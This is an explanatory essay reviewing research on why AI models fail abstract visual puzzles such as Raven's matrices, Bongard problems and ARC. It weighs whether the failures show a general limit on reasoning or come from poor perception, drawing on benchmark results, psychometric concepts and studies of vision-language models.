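# Whether AI Failures on Abstract Visual Puzzles Reflect a General Limit on Reasoning

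## The puzzles, the models and the question

Abstract visual reasoning is the skill of finding a rule in a few pictures of shapes or coloured grids and applying it to a new case, with little need for words or knowledge about the world. Psychologists have tested people with such puzzles since the 1930s. AI researchers adopted them to test reasoning because a system could not solve them by recalling what it had read, and for years their models did badly. In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) showed 48 very simple grid puzzles as pictures to GPT-4V, then OpenAI's image-reading model. The model solved about a quarter of them, while people solved 95%. The researchers concluded that a "large gap in basic abstract reasoning" separated humans from AI.

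That conclusion rests on a disputable inference from failure on puzzles to a general deficit in reasoning. The model may have misread the pictures, or it may have lacked a skill that matters for little besides grid puzzles. Models have since overtaken the average person on the best-known set of these puzzles, which makes the old failures easier to study but does not by itself explain them. It is still unsettled whether the failures had one cause that also affects other tasks, or several causes specific to the puzzles.

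### Matrices, Bongard problems and grids

John C. Raven and Lionel Penrose developed Raven's Progressive Matrices in 1936. Each item shows a grid pattern, often three by three, with the bottom-right piece missing, and the test-taker picks the piece that completes it from six to eight candidates. The standard form has 60 items in rising order of difficulty. AI researchers mostly use imitations, including RAVEN, a set of 70,000 computer-generated matrices.

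Bongard problems come from a 1967 book on pattern recognition by the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard. Each has twelve small drawings, six on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to state in words a rule that holds for one side and fails for the other. Some rules are familiar, such as triangles against quadrilaterals. Others need a concept that the solver has probably never used before. In one problem, every shape has a narrow "neck", which is horizontal on one side and vertical on the other. Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) write in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* that Raven's matrices have deeper logic and plainer pictures, while a Bongard problem forces the solver to work out from scratch which visual feature matters.

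The third family is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. (The AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a text quiz also abbreviated ARC, is unrelated.) An ARC task has a few demonstrations, typically three. Each is a pair of coloured grids, one before a transformation and one after. The solver works out the transformation and applies it to a new grid, drawing the whole output cell by cell. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, in ten colours. An answer counts only if its size and every cell are right, so guessing almost never works, whereas a blind guess on an eight-option matrix is right one time in eight.

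ARC-AGI-1 is the original version of ARC, and ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the format but has harder rules. In ARC-AGI-3, the solver instead plays small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid in sixteen colours, with no instructions and no stated goal (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). ConceptARC, the source of the 48 puzzles above, is a separate and easier collection of 480 tasks around sixteen concepts such as "inside and outside".

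People often fail these puzzles too. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,729 people on 800 ARC tasks, with three attempts at each. The average success rate was 76.2% on the easier half and 64.2% on the harder half, though 790 of the tasks were solved by at least one person. In the human data that Langenfeld and colleagues use, the average person solves about 47 of 99 problems from Bongard's set. A model that fails half of the Bongard problems therefore does about as well as the average person, and a model's failures are most informative on puzzles that nearly everyone solves.

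### One puzzle in three steps

Ahrabian, Sourati and colleagues (2024), in *The Curious Case of Nonverbal Abstract Reasoning with Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, print a matrix small enough to work through in full:

| | Left column | Right column |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | triangle, solid blue lines | diamond, solid blue lines |
| Bottom row | triangle, patterned yellow lines | ? |

The solver first has to see the puzzle, which means turning the image into a description of the shape, line style, colour and position of each of the three figures and six answer options. The solver then has to find the rule. From left to right, the shape changes from triangle to diamond and the lines stay the same. From top to bottom, the shape stays the same and the lines change from solid blue to patterned yellow. Finally, the solver applies the rule by taking the shape from the cell above the gap (diamond)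 and the lines from the cell to its left (patterned yellow), then choosing the option that combines them, which is option 1.

A mistake at any step loses the same single mark. Someone who misreads the yellow lines as solid will reason correctly from that mistake to a solid yellow diamond. Someone who sees everything correctly but settles on a looser rule, such as that neighbouring cells must differ, will find several options acceptable. A solver with the right rule can still name the wrong option. Ahrabian and colleagues graded GPT-4V's written reasoning by hand on 50 such puzzles. Both the reasoning and the answer were right in 26% of them, only the reasoning in 16%, and only the answer in 10%. An accuracy score would therefore have been 36%, which is lower than the 42% of puzzles where the model found the rule and higher than the 26% where it found the rule and used it correctly.

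A right answer proves less than it seems to, as well. The same team tried a shortcut that contains no reasoning about rules. It turns each picture into a list of numbers, *q*, and estimates the missing cell by arithmetic:

*q*(bottom right) = *q*(bottom left) + *q*(top right) − *q*(top left)

It then picks the option whose numbers are nearest. With numbers from CLIP, a widely used image encoder, the shortcut scored 48% on the 50 puzzles, where chance is about 17%. On a sample from RAVEN, it scored 10%, a little below chance.

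### How a model takes in a picture

A language model converts tokens, which are short pieces of text, into lists of numbers (vectors) and uses them to predict the next token. It cannot take a photograph as input. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes a vision-language model (VLM), which can, as having three parts: a visual encoder, a language model, and a connection that lets the language model use the encoder's output. The encoder commonly cuts the image into small square patches, makes a vector from each, and combines information across the vectors so that each reflects its patch's surroundings. The language model then processes the resulting visual tokens much as it processes words and writes its answer one token at a time.

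*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the encoder in Gemma 3, an open model from Google, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, 64 along each side. Averaging neighbouring patches reduces these to 256 visual tokens, and a last step converts them to the vector size that the language model uses. Each visual token therefore represents a square 56 pixels wide. If a 30-by-30 ARC grid fills the image, each cell is about 30 pixels wide, so a token covers the area of about three and a half cells, and its edges do not line up with theirs. Information need not be lost, since one vector can record several colours, but the language model does not receive the cells one by one.

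When the same grid is typed out as digits, the model receives 900 exact values, but two vertically adjacent cells are thirty values apart. Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025) hypothesize that, in ARC, text flattens a two-dimensional layout into a line, while images keep the layout but can blur cells where patch and cell sizes don't match.

### Most ARC scores are scores on text

Models attempting ARC tasks have mostly received numbers rather than the coloured grids that articles about ARC nearly always show. In its native form a task is a file of integers, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* treats colours as one way to display it. The reader can choose which colour represents each integer. In the guide's miniature example, a two-by-two grid with a 1 in one corner and zeros elsewhere turns into four 1s. The same happens with a 4 and with a 6, and the solver must say what happens to a grid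 with an 8 in the corner. ARC Prize accepts models with no image input for its official leaderboard.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) confirm in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* that nearly all ARC evaluations, including the prize competitions, use this integer encoding. They also found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3, at medium effort and without tools, solved 77.1% of ConceptARC from integers but only 5.6% from images. People, working from images with one attempt counted, solved 73%.

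Some models do receive images, chiefly in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize reports that the second-placed entry in a 2026 competition round shows its model rendered pictures of the game board. For ARC-AGI-1 and 2, the input can be assumed to be text unless stated otherwise. So a model's failure on ARC usually cannot come from its image encoder, which isn't used on text, and its success is no evidence that it can interpret images.

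### What matrix tests mean in people

These puzzles get much of their authority from human intelligence testing. In the early 1940s the psychologist Raymond Cattell divided general intelligence into fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar kinds of problems, and crystallised intelligence, which draws on what a person has already learned and is typically measured with vocabulary tests. The distinction appeals to researchers who study language models, because these models are trained on more text than any person could read and may pass a knowledge-heavy test from memory. Chollet designed ARC to measure fluid intelligence, and restricted the knowledge it requires to basics such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

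A second idea is the positive manifold, the pattern in which scores on all the tests in a set correlate positively across test-takers. Charles Spearman described it in 1904 from schoolchildren's results. Marks in classics and French correlated at 0.83, and even mathematics and the ability to tell musical pitches apart correlated at 0.45. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* describes the positive manifold as one of the most replicated findings in psychology.

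The general factor, *g*, is the single statistical dimension that best summarises a positive manifold. A test's loading is its correlation with that dimension. In people, *g* typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences between individuals on a given test. Spearman thought *g* was a real mental ability used in every task. Others accept the statistics but deny that they reflect such an ability. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* sets out one alternative, process overlap theory, in which each test item draws on several mental processes and no process is common to all items. Tests correlate because the sets of processes they draw on overlap. Both accounts predict positive correlations between tests, so finding those correlations is not enough to choose between them.

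Raven's matrices have one of the highest *g* loadings of any test, around 0.80 compared with an average of about 0.60. They need no reading or writing and little explanation, which is why the British armed forces could give a 20-minute version to every entrant from 1942. *Searching for G* (Garcia-Garzon, Abad and Garrido, 2019) found that the last twelve items of the standard form are enough to measure *g* reliably, so a psychologist can learn a fair amount about a person from a very short test. That inference is justified by correlations among people's test scores. Whether matrix scores are as informative about a model depends on correlations among models' scores, which can't be inferred from the human data.

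### Three claims and four views

Writers who call puzzle failures a sign of something general may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is co-occurrence, meaning that the models that fail matrices also tend to fail Bongard problems, arithmetic or planning. This pattern in scores is easy to find, because a small or poorly trained model does badly at almost everything. A stronger claim is shared cause, meaning that one property of a model produces its failures on several tasks, so that changing the property changes them all. Co-occurrence can arise without any such property, as process overlap theory illustrates.

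The remaining claim, about transfer, is that fixing one failure fixes the others. This claim and the claim of a shared cause can each be true without the other. Suppose poor visual perception causes a model to fail on both matrices and charts. Training it on a million matrices might raise its matrix score through practice without improving its perception or its chart reading. Or suppose the two failures have unrelated causes. Training on matrices might still teach the model to check an answer before giving it, and so raise both scores. An experiment on transfer is therefore evidence about shared cause only if the experimenter knows what the training changed.

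There are four views of why models fail these puzzles. The general-limit view is that models lack some capacity that all reasoning needs, and that puzzles expose this because models cannot make up for it with knowledge. The poor-perception view is that models reason well enough but perceive the picture wrongly or imprecisely. A narrower version blames one visual weakness, trouble tracking which features belong to which object when a scene contains several. The separate-skills view is that the failures have no common cause and reflect a number of task-specific gaps, which developers close one at a time.

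| View | Puzzle put into text | Models compared across benchmarks | Model trained on puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| General limit | Failures persist | Puzzle scores track text-only reasoning, even among models of similar overall strength | Real improvement spreads to reasoning in text; otherwise gains vanish on new kinds of puzzle |
| Poor perception | Most failures disappear | Puzzle scores track simple tests of seeing | Gains spread to other image tasks, hardly to text |
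| One visual weakness | Failures disappear mainly where several objects share features | Puzzle scores track counting and search in crowded scenes | Gains spread to other crowded scenes |
| Separate skills | Result varies from puzzle to puzzle | Rankings of models change with the puzzle family | Gains stay with the trained family |

The text column needs the most care because translating a puzzle into text changes it. A human-written description such as "a diamond with patterned yellow lines" has already picked out the features that matter and done part of the rule-finding, whereas rows of integers leave the solver to rebuild the shapes. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) compares nine ways to type out an ARC grid and reports that a poor choice lowers performance by around 10%. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) reports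 a larger effect on the opening level of an ARC-AGI-3 game. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used 200 to 300 moves on the raw integers without finishing, but needed only 12 to 24 when given a picture of the same board. A person needs about 10. Banwait ran each condition once, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a model that fails on text and succeeds on the picture does not lack the reasoning that the level requires. A failure that persists in text therefore supports the general-limit view only if the model can recover the layout from that text.

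## The view that puzzle failures show a general limit on reasoning

The argument for a general limit has four steps:

1. Matrix, Bongard and grid puzzles need very little knowledge, so they isolate one ability: forming a new rule from a few examples.
2. All reasoning uses that ability.
3. Models fail puzzles that most people find easy.
4. Models therefore lack something that all reasoning needs.

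The models of 2023 and 2024 clearly failed abstract visual puzzles. The claim that these puzzles isolate the ability to form rules depends on their design, and François Chollet gave the fullest defence of this claim. The claim that all reasoning uses this same ability is the weakest, because most of its support comes from tests on people.

### Chollet's case for measuring how a system learns

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that AI researchers were wrong to measure progress towards intelligence by comparing the skill of machines and people at particular tasks, such as chess. Skill at chess is evidence of intelligence in a person, because nobody is born knowing the game and anyone who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it. But Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, got its skill from its programmers and could do nothing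 except play chess.

Chollet argues that developers can raise a system's skill without making it much better at generalising, by building in knowledge (which he calls priors) or by giving it more training data. His extreme example is a lookup table that stores past situations and, when a new one arrives, copies the action attached to the nearest match. With unlimited data, such a table could master any video game while barely generalising. He also cites OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of Dota 2 play and beat top human players. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its opening to the public, players below champion level found reliable ways to beat it.

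Chollet therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, the rate at which a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into new skills. Schematically, each task contributes the expected value of

(skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a stated range of tasks, weighted by how much each task matters. Generalisation difficulty is high when the simplest solution that fits the training situations would fail in the situations that come later. If two systems reach the same skill after the same training, the one that began with less built-in knowledge is the more intelligent. A system that could already do the task before training scores poorly, however well it performs.

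Chollet designed ARC to keep the denominator of that fraction small. Each task offers only a few demonstrations. People made most of the tasks by hand, so a developer cannot generate endless practice material, and the evaluation tasks are supposed to be new to both the system and its developers. Chollet expressed an early form of the general-limit view in 2019, when he wrote that no existing machine-learning technique seemed able to approach ARC because deep-learning models could handle only situations close to their training data.

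He was more careful about what ARC scores would mean. He suggested that a system with human-level ARC performance could learn a wide range of everyday human tasks from a handful of demonstrations. As evidence, he noted that people's scores on similar intelligence tests predict their success at other cognitive tasks. He called these claims "highly speculative" and listed among ARC's weaknesses that nobody had shown that its scores predict performance on anything else.

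His argument also leaves a gap in the case for the general-limit view. The point about bought skill explains why a high score can overstate a system's intelligence, but it gives no reason to rule out that a low score understates it, and the general-limit view relies on low scores. Some readers also doubt the definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one form of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it.

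### Early results on matrices

Vision-language models did poorly on the first large tests with matrices. Ahrabian and colleagues tested 24 models. For the 22 open models, a program recorded which option each chose on three sets of puzzles: IQ50 (50 puzzles from the internet), 3,500 matrices from RAVEN, and 175 problems from China's civil service examination. No model beat chance on all three sets. The best score on each set was about what a model would get by always giving the most common answer.

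| Puzzle set | Chance | Always the most common answer | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQ50 | 16.7% | 22.0% | 24.0% |
| RAVEN sample | 12.5% | 13.0% | 13.1% |
| Civil service examination | 25.0% | 31.4% | 31.4% |

Larger models did no better than smaller ones. The team graded the two closed models by hand, on IQ50 only. GPT-4V gave a right answer with right reasoning 26% of the time, compared with 10% for Google's Gemini Pro and 4% for the best open model. Twenty-five college-level volunteers, who did ten puzzles each, averaged 95.9%.

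The most important result for the general-limit view comes from a version of IQ50 in which a person described each puzzle in words instead of pictures. In one puzzle, three cells of a two-by-two grid contain a yellow percentage sign, the model must choose what belongs in the fourth, and option 1 is a yellow percentage sign. Most models still did badly. If they had failed only because they misread images, most of those failures should have disappeared, especially since a person who describes a puzzle in words has already done part of the rule-finding. Ahrabian and colleagues expected similar shortcomings in other reasoning tasks, citing the "fundamental and not task-specific nature of the observed problems".

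GPT-4V, the strongest model in the study, was the exception. It did well from descriptions but failed most of the same puzzles as pictures, so much of its difficulty must have been in turning the picture into a description. The open models that failed in both formats were weak in ways that had little to do with abstraction. When the researchers asked the 14 instruction-tuned ones to reason step by step, only four gave coherent responses. A model that cannot write a coherent explanation will fail most tests of reasoning, so its failure on both the puzzles and other reasoning tests is little evidence of a shared cause.

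GPT-4V also improved with help, which counts against the view that it lacks the reasoning capacity these puzzles require. Its performance on pictures rose by as much as 100% when the researchers pointed out its most prominent error, and by a similar amount when they first showed it worked examples. One correction included the statement "Option 1 does not have a small circle inside it", which gave the model a fact about the picture but left it to find the rule.

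### What the hints in PuzzleVQA located

In *PUZZLEVQA*, Chia, Toh and colleagues (2024) tried to find the step at which models go wrong. They generated 2,000 puzzles about numbers, colours, sizes and shapes from 20 templates. On puzzles with a single concept, GPT-4V scored 46.4%, compared with 27.1% for guessing. On a sample of 40 puzzles, 23 university students averaged 91.6% and GPT-4V scored 47.5%.

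The researchers then gave the models more and more of the solution. In one puzzle, a hexagon has six coloured parts, one hidden by a question mark. The first hint lists the visible colours in order. The next adds the rule that opposite parts have the same colour. The last applies the rule and stops just before the answer: the missing part is opposite a blue part, so its colour should be...

When given the description and the rule, GPT-4V and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus solved nearly all the puzzles. Chia and colleagues concluded that these two models were weak at seeing the puzzle and finding the rule, but could apply a rule once they had it. The open model LLaVA-13B and Gemini Pro improved most when they also got the final hint, which leaves almost nothing to work out, so their main weakness was in applying rules.

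The results for GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus give the general-limit view some support, because the puzzles are meant to isolate the ability to find the rule. One of GPT-4V's published mistakes is hard to attribute to perception. Given a three-by-three grid of circles with one missing, the model correctly describes the visible circles, including a top row that runs large, small, large. It then proposes that every row contains one circle of each size, which contradicts its description of the top row.

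But the four models did not all fail at the same step, which weakens the idea that they lacked the same ability. GPT-4V also scored 67.5% on number puzzles but 35.0% on size puzzles, where guessing gives 33.3%. A model that could not form rules should have struggled with numbers too. A simpler explanation is that a printed numeral is easier to read than the relative size of a circle. The improved scores with hints cannot settle this, because the hints reveal so much of each solution that Chia and colleagues treat those scores as an optimistic upper bound.

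### Whether a matrix score means the same thing in a model

The claim that all reasoning uses the ability behind the puzzles gets its plausibility from the correlations among people's test scores. Reading a model's matrix score in the same way requires measurement invariance, which means that the test measures the same thing in both groups. Formally, test-takers with the same level of the underlying ability must have the same chance of each answer, whichever group they belong to:

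P(answer | ability, group) = P(answer | ability)

A mathematics exam full of long word problems breaks this condition when some of the pupils are still learning English. For them the exam is partly a test of English, so they lose marks that native speakers with the same mathematical ability keep. A low mark therefore doesn't show that a pupil is weak at mathematics.

The CLIP arithmetic shortcut scored 48% on IQ50, beating GPT-4V, but did no better than guessing on RAVEN, another set of matrices. People do well on both sets. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gives their average on RAVEN as 81.4%, citing the dataset's makers. We could reasonably expect a person who got 48% on IQ50 by working out rules to have some success on RAVEN, but the shortcut's 48% does not predict even its score on other matrices, let alone its ability to plan or do arithmetic.

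The opposite error, a low score from a system that has the ability, is a bigger problem for the general-limit argument. In one small example, Gemini 3.1 Pro finished an ARC-AGI-3 level only when it could see the board.

Psychologists can check for invariance by fitting the same statistical model to each group's answers and comparing the estimates, such as how hard each item is. If models tend to miss different items from the ones people find hard, the test is probably measuring something different in the two groups. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that a model's score on a psychological test cannot be interpreted like a human's until someone has made this check.

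Personality tests designed for humans can work badly on language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dorner and colleagues gave three language models a standard questionnaire. The models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites. Their answers lacked the five-factor structure found in human answers, even where a routine check of the test's internal consistency gave good results. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality, and concluded that such tests need adapting before they are used on models.

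These results show that invariance has to be tested, but not that matrix tests fail in the same way, since matrices have right answers and questionnaires do not. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore recommends describing a model's score by the behaviour that the test measured, and using the human term only where someone has demonstrated equivalence. By that rule, a model's RAVEN score is its accuracy at completing matrices, and calling it fluid intelligence would need further evidence.

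The claim about all reasoning could still be true. Its defenders could argue for it directly, by saying that any new problem forces the solver to work out a rule that nobody has supplied. That may be true of discovery, but it is less obviously true of deduction, where the solver is given the rules and has to follow them correctly through many steps.

### The objection that the puzzles are too narrow

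Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) write in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* that they know of no evidence that ARC scores track *g* or fluid intelligence, even in people. ARC looks like Raven's matrices, but constructing an answer grid requires more searching than choosing from given options, and tasks that look alike can depend on different abilities.

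Arkoudas and Batzoglou mainly argue that Raven's matrices and ARC cover only one part of fluid reasoning. The leading theory of human intelligence divides fluid reasoning into three parts: deduction, which psychologists test mostly with words; reasoning about quantities; and induction, which they often test with figures. Raven's and ARC cover only induction. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also cite a 2015 paper by the psychologist Gignac, who advises against using Raven's alone to estimate *g*. His advice seems to conflict with the finding that twelve Raven items are enough to measure *g* reliably, but a test can be reliable and still miss part of what it is meant to measure.

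They also distinguish two kinds of abstraction. Perceptual abstraction lets us see that two differently drawn shapes are both triangles. Conceptual abstraction lets us group a thermometer, a clock and a yardstick as measuring instruments, although they look nothing alike, and form ideas such as entropy or natural selection. They place ARC and Raven's between the two, but much closer to the perceptual kind. They argue that science and mathematics depend mostly on concepts that people build and use through language, which these puzzles leave out by design.

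One answer is that ARC never had to cover everything, because it is striking enough that powerful models fail at what ordinary people can do. Arkoudas and Batzoglou reply that the comparison is unfair, because human visual processing has had hundreds of millions of years to evolve. Nonverbal tests spread partly because the US Army needed a fair way to assess illiterate and foreign-born recruits in the First World War. Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that, by the same standard, a visual test is unfair to a test-taker with poor sight. The comparison to poor sight fits matrix puzzles better than ARC, where a model's equivalent handicap is usually that it has to reconstruct shapes from rows of digits.

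A better reply concedes that the puzzles do not represent reasoning as a whole. A narrow test can still expose a general deficit if passing it requires something that every kind of reasoning requires. For example, asking someone to repeat three words tests almost none of their mental life, but if they failed because they could not hold three words in mind for five seconds, we would expect them to have trouble with nearly everything else. On this reply, it does not matter that the puzzles leave out language, but it does matter whether the failures come from lacking the required ability or from difficulty taking in the puzzle.

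GPT-4's scores on ARC grids presented as text are the best early evidence that the failures were not only visual. Lee, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave it 100 tasks from ARC's evaluation set as arrays of numbers and ran each of three prompt styles five times. GPT-4 answered 10.2% correctly when asked for a chain of reasoning, and 5.6% and 6.2% with the two styles that broke each task into smaller steps. When the researchers also required the reasoning to be correct, the scores fell to 4.0%, 3.0% and 2.4% respectively. Since no prompt style helped much, they attributed the failures to "the fundamental reasoning capabilities of LLMs".

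That conclusion goes further than the experiment does. Any cause that prompts leave alone would produce the same pattern, including trouble with recovering a two-dimensional layout from text. Lee and colleagues themselves collect results on altered versions of ARC that pull in different directions:

| Version of ARC | What changes | Approximate accuracy of language models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | nothing | 15% |
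| Mini-ARC | grids are five by five | 15% |
| 1D-ARC | each grid is a single row | 90% |
| MC-LARC | the solver picks from several answers | 75% |

A single row keeps its layout as text, so the 90% result suggests that layout was much of the problem. But the one-row tasks also have simpler rules, and Lee and colleagues credit the improvement to that. Mini-ARC supports their explanation, because a five-by-five grid should be fairly easy to reconstruct from text, yet models did no better on it. GPT-4 probably had some difficulty with the rules themselves. It is unclear how much of its failure this explains, or whether the same difficulty affected its reasoning beyond grids.

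Showing that the limit is general requires tests without pictures or grids, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou built one. Their benchmark, ProofGrid, asks models to write and check proofs in a bare symbolic logic that the prompt explains, so remembering mathematics helps little. OpenAI's o4-mini, which had scored 99.5% on a well-known mathematics competition, finished in the bottom half of 24 models and scored 6% on one proof-writing task, compared with 22% for o3. This supports the first step of the general-limit argument, because a test that needs little knowledge revealed a weakness that did not show in the competition score. It gives less support to the conclusion that the limit is general. On another proof-writing task, GPT-4.1 scored 35% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%, so only some of the models had this weakness.

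### How defenders put the case now

Recent defenders mostly accept Chollet's account of what the puzzles measure. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* says the first two versions of ARC "measured passive fluid intelligence". *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (2025) calls ARC "a powerful instrument for measuring a system's fluid intelligence" and argues that statistical pattern matching is ineffective on it because it provides few examples. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* calls Raven's matrices "the canonical measure" of fluid intelligence and tests models on them as both pictures and text.

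*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents a program with no neural network that searches for short programs able to reproduce ARC grids. It solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation tasks, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. Case and Danger call ARC "a test of fluid reasoning" and conclude that their program shows "non-trivial fluid intelligence". Chollet's definition allows this conclusion because it ties intelligence to a stated range of tasks. But if a program built to search for rules qualifies as fluidly intelligent, we cannot tell from that label alone how a system will reason outside that range.

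Defenders of this view can no longer rely on failure alone, because models now do well even on the newest version of the test. In September, ARC Prize reported a score of 62.7% in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Some of the work in Chollet's tradition now examines the quality of models' successes. *PotARCin* (2026) adopts his definition of skill acquisition and returns to ARC-AGI-1, which models have nearly saturated, to examine whether a model that solves a task has learned its rule well enough to use it again in closely related cases.

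## The view that models fail to see the puzzles

If the poor-perception view is right, most failures should disappear when a model gets the same puzzle in a form it can take in. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) describes an early test in which Webb and colleagues replaced each figure in a Raven's matrix with digits for its attributes, such as type, size and colour, and kept the relations between the cells. Language models then consistently picked the right completion, so they could find rules of this kind once they had the attributes. But Webb and colleagues had already picked out the features that matter, as people also do when they describe a puzzle in words. A fairer test would help the model see the puzzle without telling it what to look for.

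### Describing the pictures one at a time

In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to build such a test. They suspected that ARC-style puzzles favour people because people immediately recognise objects in a coloured grid. They point out that people find a puzzle much harder when it is written as nested lists of digits, even though the rule is the same. A model that struggles with pictures might be at a similar disadvantage.

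Their method has two stages:

1. **Perception.** A vision-language model receives one image from the puzzle, without the others, and describes it in words. The prompt directs it to things that people notice readily, such as objects, colours and shapes. The researchers repeat this for every image.
2. **Reasoning.** A model receives the whole puzzle, with each description next to its image, and has to find the rule and apply it.

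In the first stage, the model sees each image separately so that it cannot include the rule in a description. In one ARC task, for example, a small block in the bottom-right corner shows how far to rotate a green object in the upper left, and the position of a yellow pixel gives the angle. The model can describe all three from one grid, but it would have to compare several grids to find that the pixel controls the rotation.

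Wang and colleagues used three sets of puzzles. Mini-ARC has small ARC-style grids. Bongard-LOGO has computer-drawn versions of Bongard problems, in which the model decides whether a new drawing belongs with the positive or the negative examples. In ACRE, some objects make a board light up. After six demonstrations, the model answers that a new combination will light the board, that it won't, or that the evidence is insufficient to tell. OpenAI's GPT-4o handled both stages for Mini-ARC and Bongard-LOGO, and LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker open model, handled both for ACRE.

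| Puzzles | Model | Images only | Images with the model's own descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05% | 20.13% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% | 34.5% |

Random guessing on Bongard-LOGO is right half the time, so the descriptions roughly doubled GPT-4o's lead over chance, from 12 percentage points to 23. The gain on ACRE is less impressive because LLaVA-1.5, using its own descriptions, only reached about 33%, which is what guessing among the three answers would score if each prediction counts separately.

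LLaVA-1.5 did far better on ACRE when it reasoned from GPT-4o's descriptions instead of its own, scoring 82.5%. GPT-4o scored 93.0% working alone from the images, so the better descriptions closed about 85% of the gap between the two models. This is the paper's best evidence for the poor-perception view, because LLaVA-1.5 must have been able to do most of the reasoning that ACRE requires. That reasoning is fairly narrow, however, since every ACRE puzzle is about which objects switch on the board. The experiment also did not test how well GPT-4o reasons from LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, which would be useful to know.

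### What remained after the model could see

Wang and colleagues also read the models' reasoning on a sample of tasks and assigned each failure to one of four steps: seeing the demonstrations, finding the rule, seeing the test image, or applying the rule. If a model made several mistakes, they counted only the earliest. They concluded that about 80% of failures came from perception.

This way of counting hides later mistakes. A model that misreads the first demonstration counts as a perception failure whether or not it could have found the rule. Some of the hidden mistakes appeared once the model had descriptions. In the 100 Bongard-LOGO tasks the researchers examined, perception errors fell from 32 to 13, but errors in finding the rule rose from 5 to 12. In the 50 Mini-ARC tasks, perception errors fell from 39 to 24, while errors in finding or applying the rule rose from 5 to 13. With 15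 fewer perception errors and eight more reasoning errors, the model got seven more Mini-ARC tasks right.

Rearranging the same counts shows how often a model solved a puzzle it had read correctly. The table is based on the assumption that the model read the puzzle correctly whenever its answer was right.

| Puzzles | Help given | Tasks examined | Read correctly | Solved | Solved, of those read correctly |
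|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | none | 50 | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| Mini-ARC | own descriptions | 50 | 26 | 13 | 50% |
| Bongard-LOGO | none | 100 | 68 | 62 | 91% |
| Bongard-LOGO | own descriptions | 100 | 87 | 73 | 84% |
| ACRE | none | 50 | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| ACRE | own descriptions | 50 | 25 | 18 | 72% |
| ACRE | GPT-4o's descriptions | 50 | 50 | 41 | 82% |

On Bongard-LOGO, GPT-4o usually got the answer if it read the drawings correctly, as the poor-perception view predicts. On Mini-ARC, the descriptions more than doubled the number of tasks it read correctly, but it still solved only half of those, so something besides poor perception also limited it. Even with descriptions, GPT-4o failed about 80% of the full Mini-ARC set, and the language models in Lee and colleagues' figures, which had no image to misread, did no better.

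It is also uncertain how much of the improvement came from better perception. Wang and colleagues attribute all of it to perception, because the descriptions do not make the rule any easier to find. But the two-stage method also gives the model extra computation, since it writes about every image before starting the puzzle. It also puts the content into words, which may suit a language model even when the words add no information. A phrase such as "a red square above a blue circle" ties each colour to its shape, which would help a model that makes binding errors (attaching features to the wrong objects). A useful control would have the model write equally long but irrelevant notes about each image. If its score still rose, better perception could not explain all of the improvement.

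GPT-4o, released in 2024, and LLaVA-1.5, released in 2023, were already old when the paper appeared, so these results explain the early failures better than they explain any that remain.

### How VRIQ's diagnosis changed

The most striking numbers for the poor-perception view come from *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026), a collection of 1,391 puzzles in the style of IQ tests. It covers matrices, sequences, odd-one-out problems, rotated figures and three-dimensional shapes, with one set of each type using abstract figures and another using real-world objects. In the first version of the study, the researchers followed up each failed puzzle with questions about facts in the picture and questions that tested the logic in text alone. They attributed 56% of failures to perception alone, 43% to perception and reasoning together, and 1% to reasoning alone.

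The 1% figure understates the role of reasoning because it leaves out the 43% of failures in which both perception and reasoning went wrong. Reasoning was at fault in 44% of failures altogether, so perfect perception would have fixed at most 56%.

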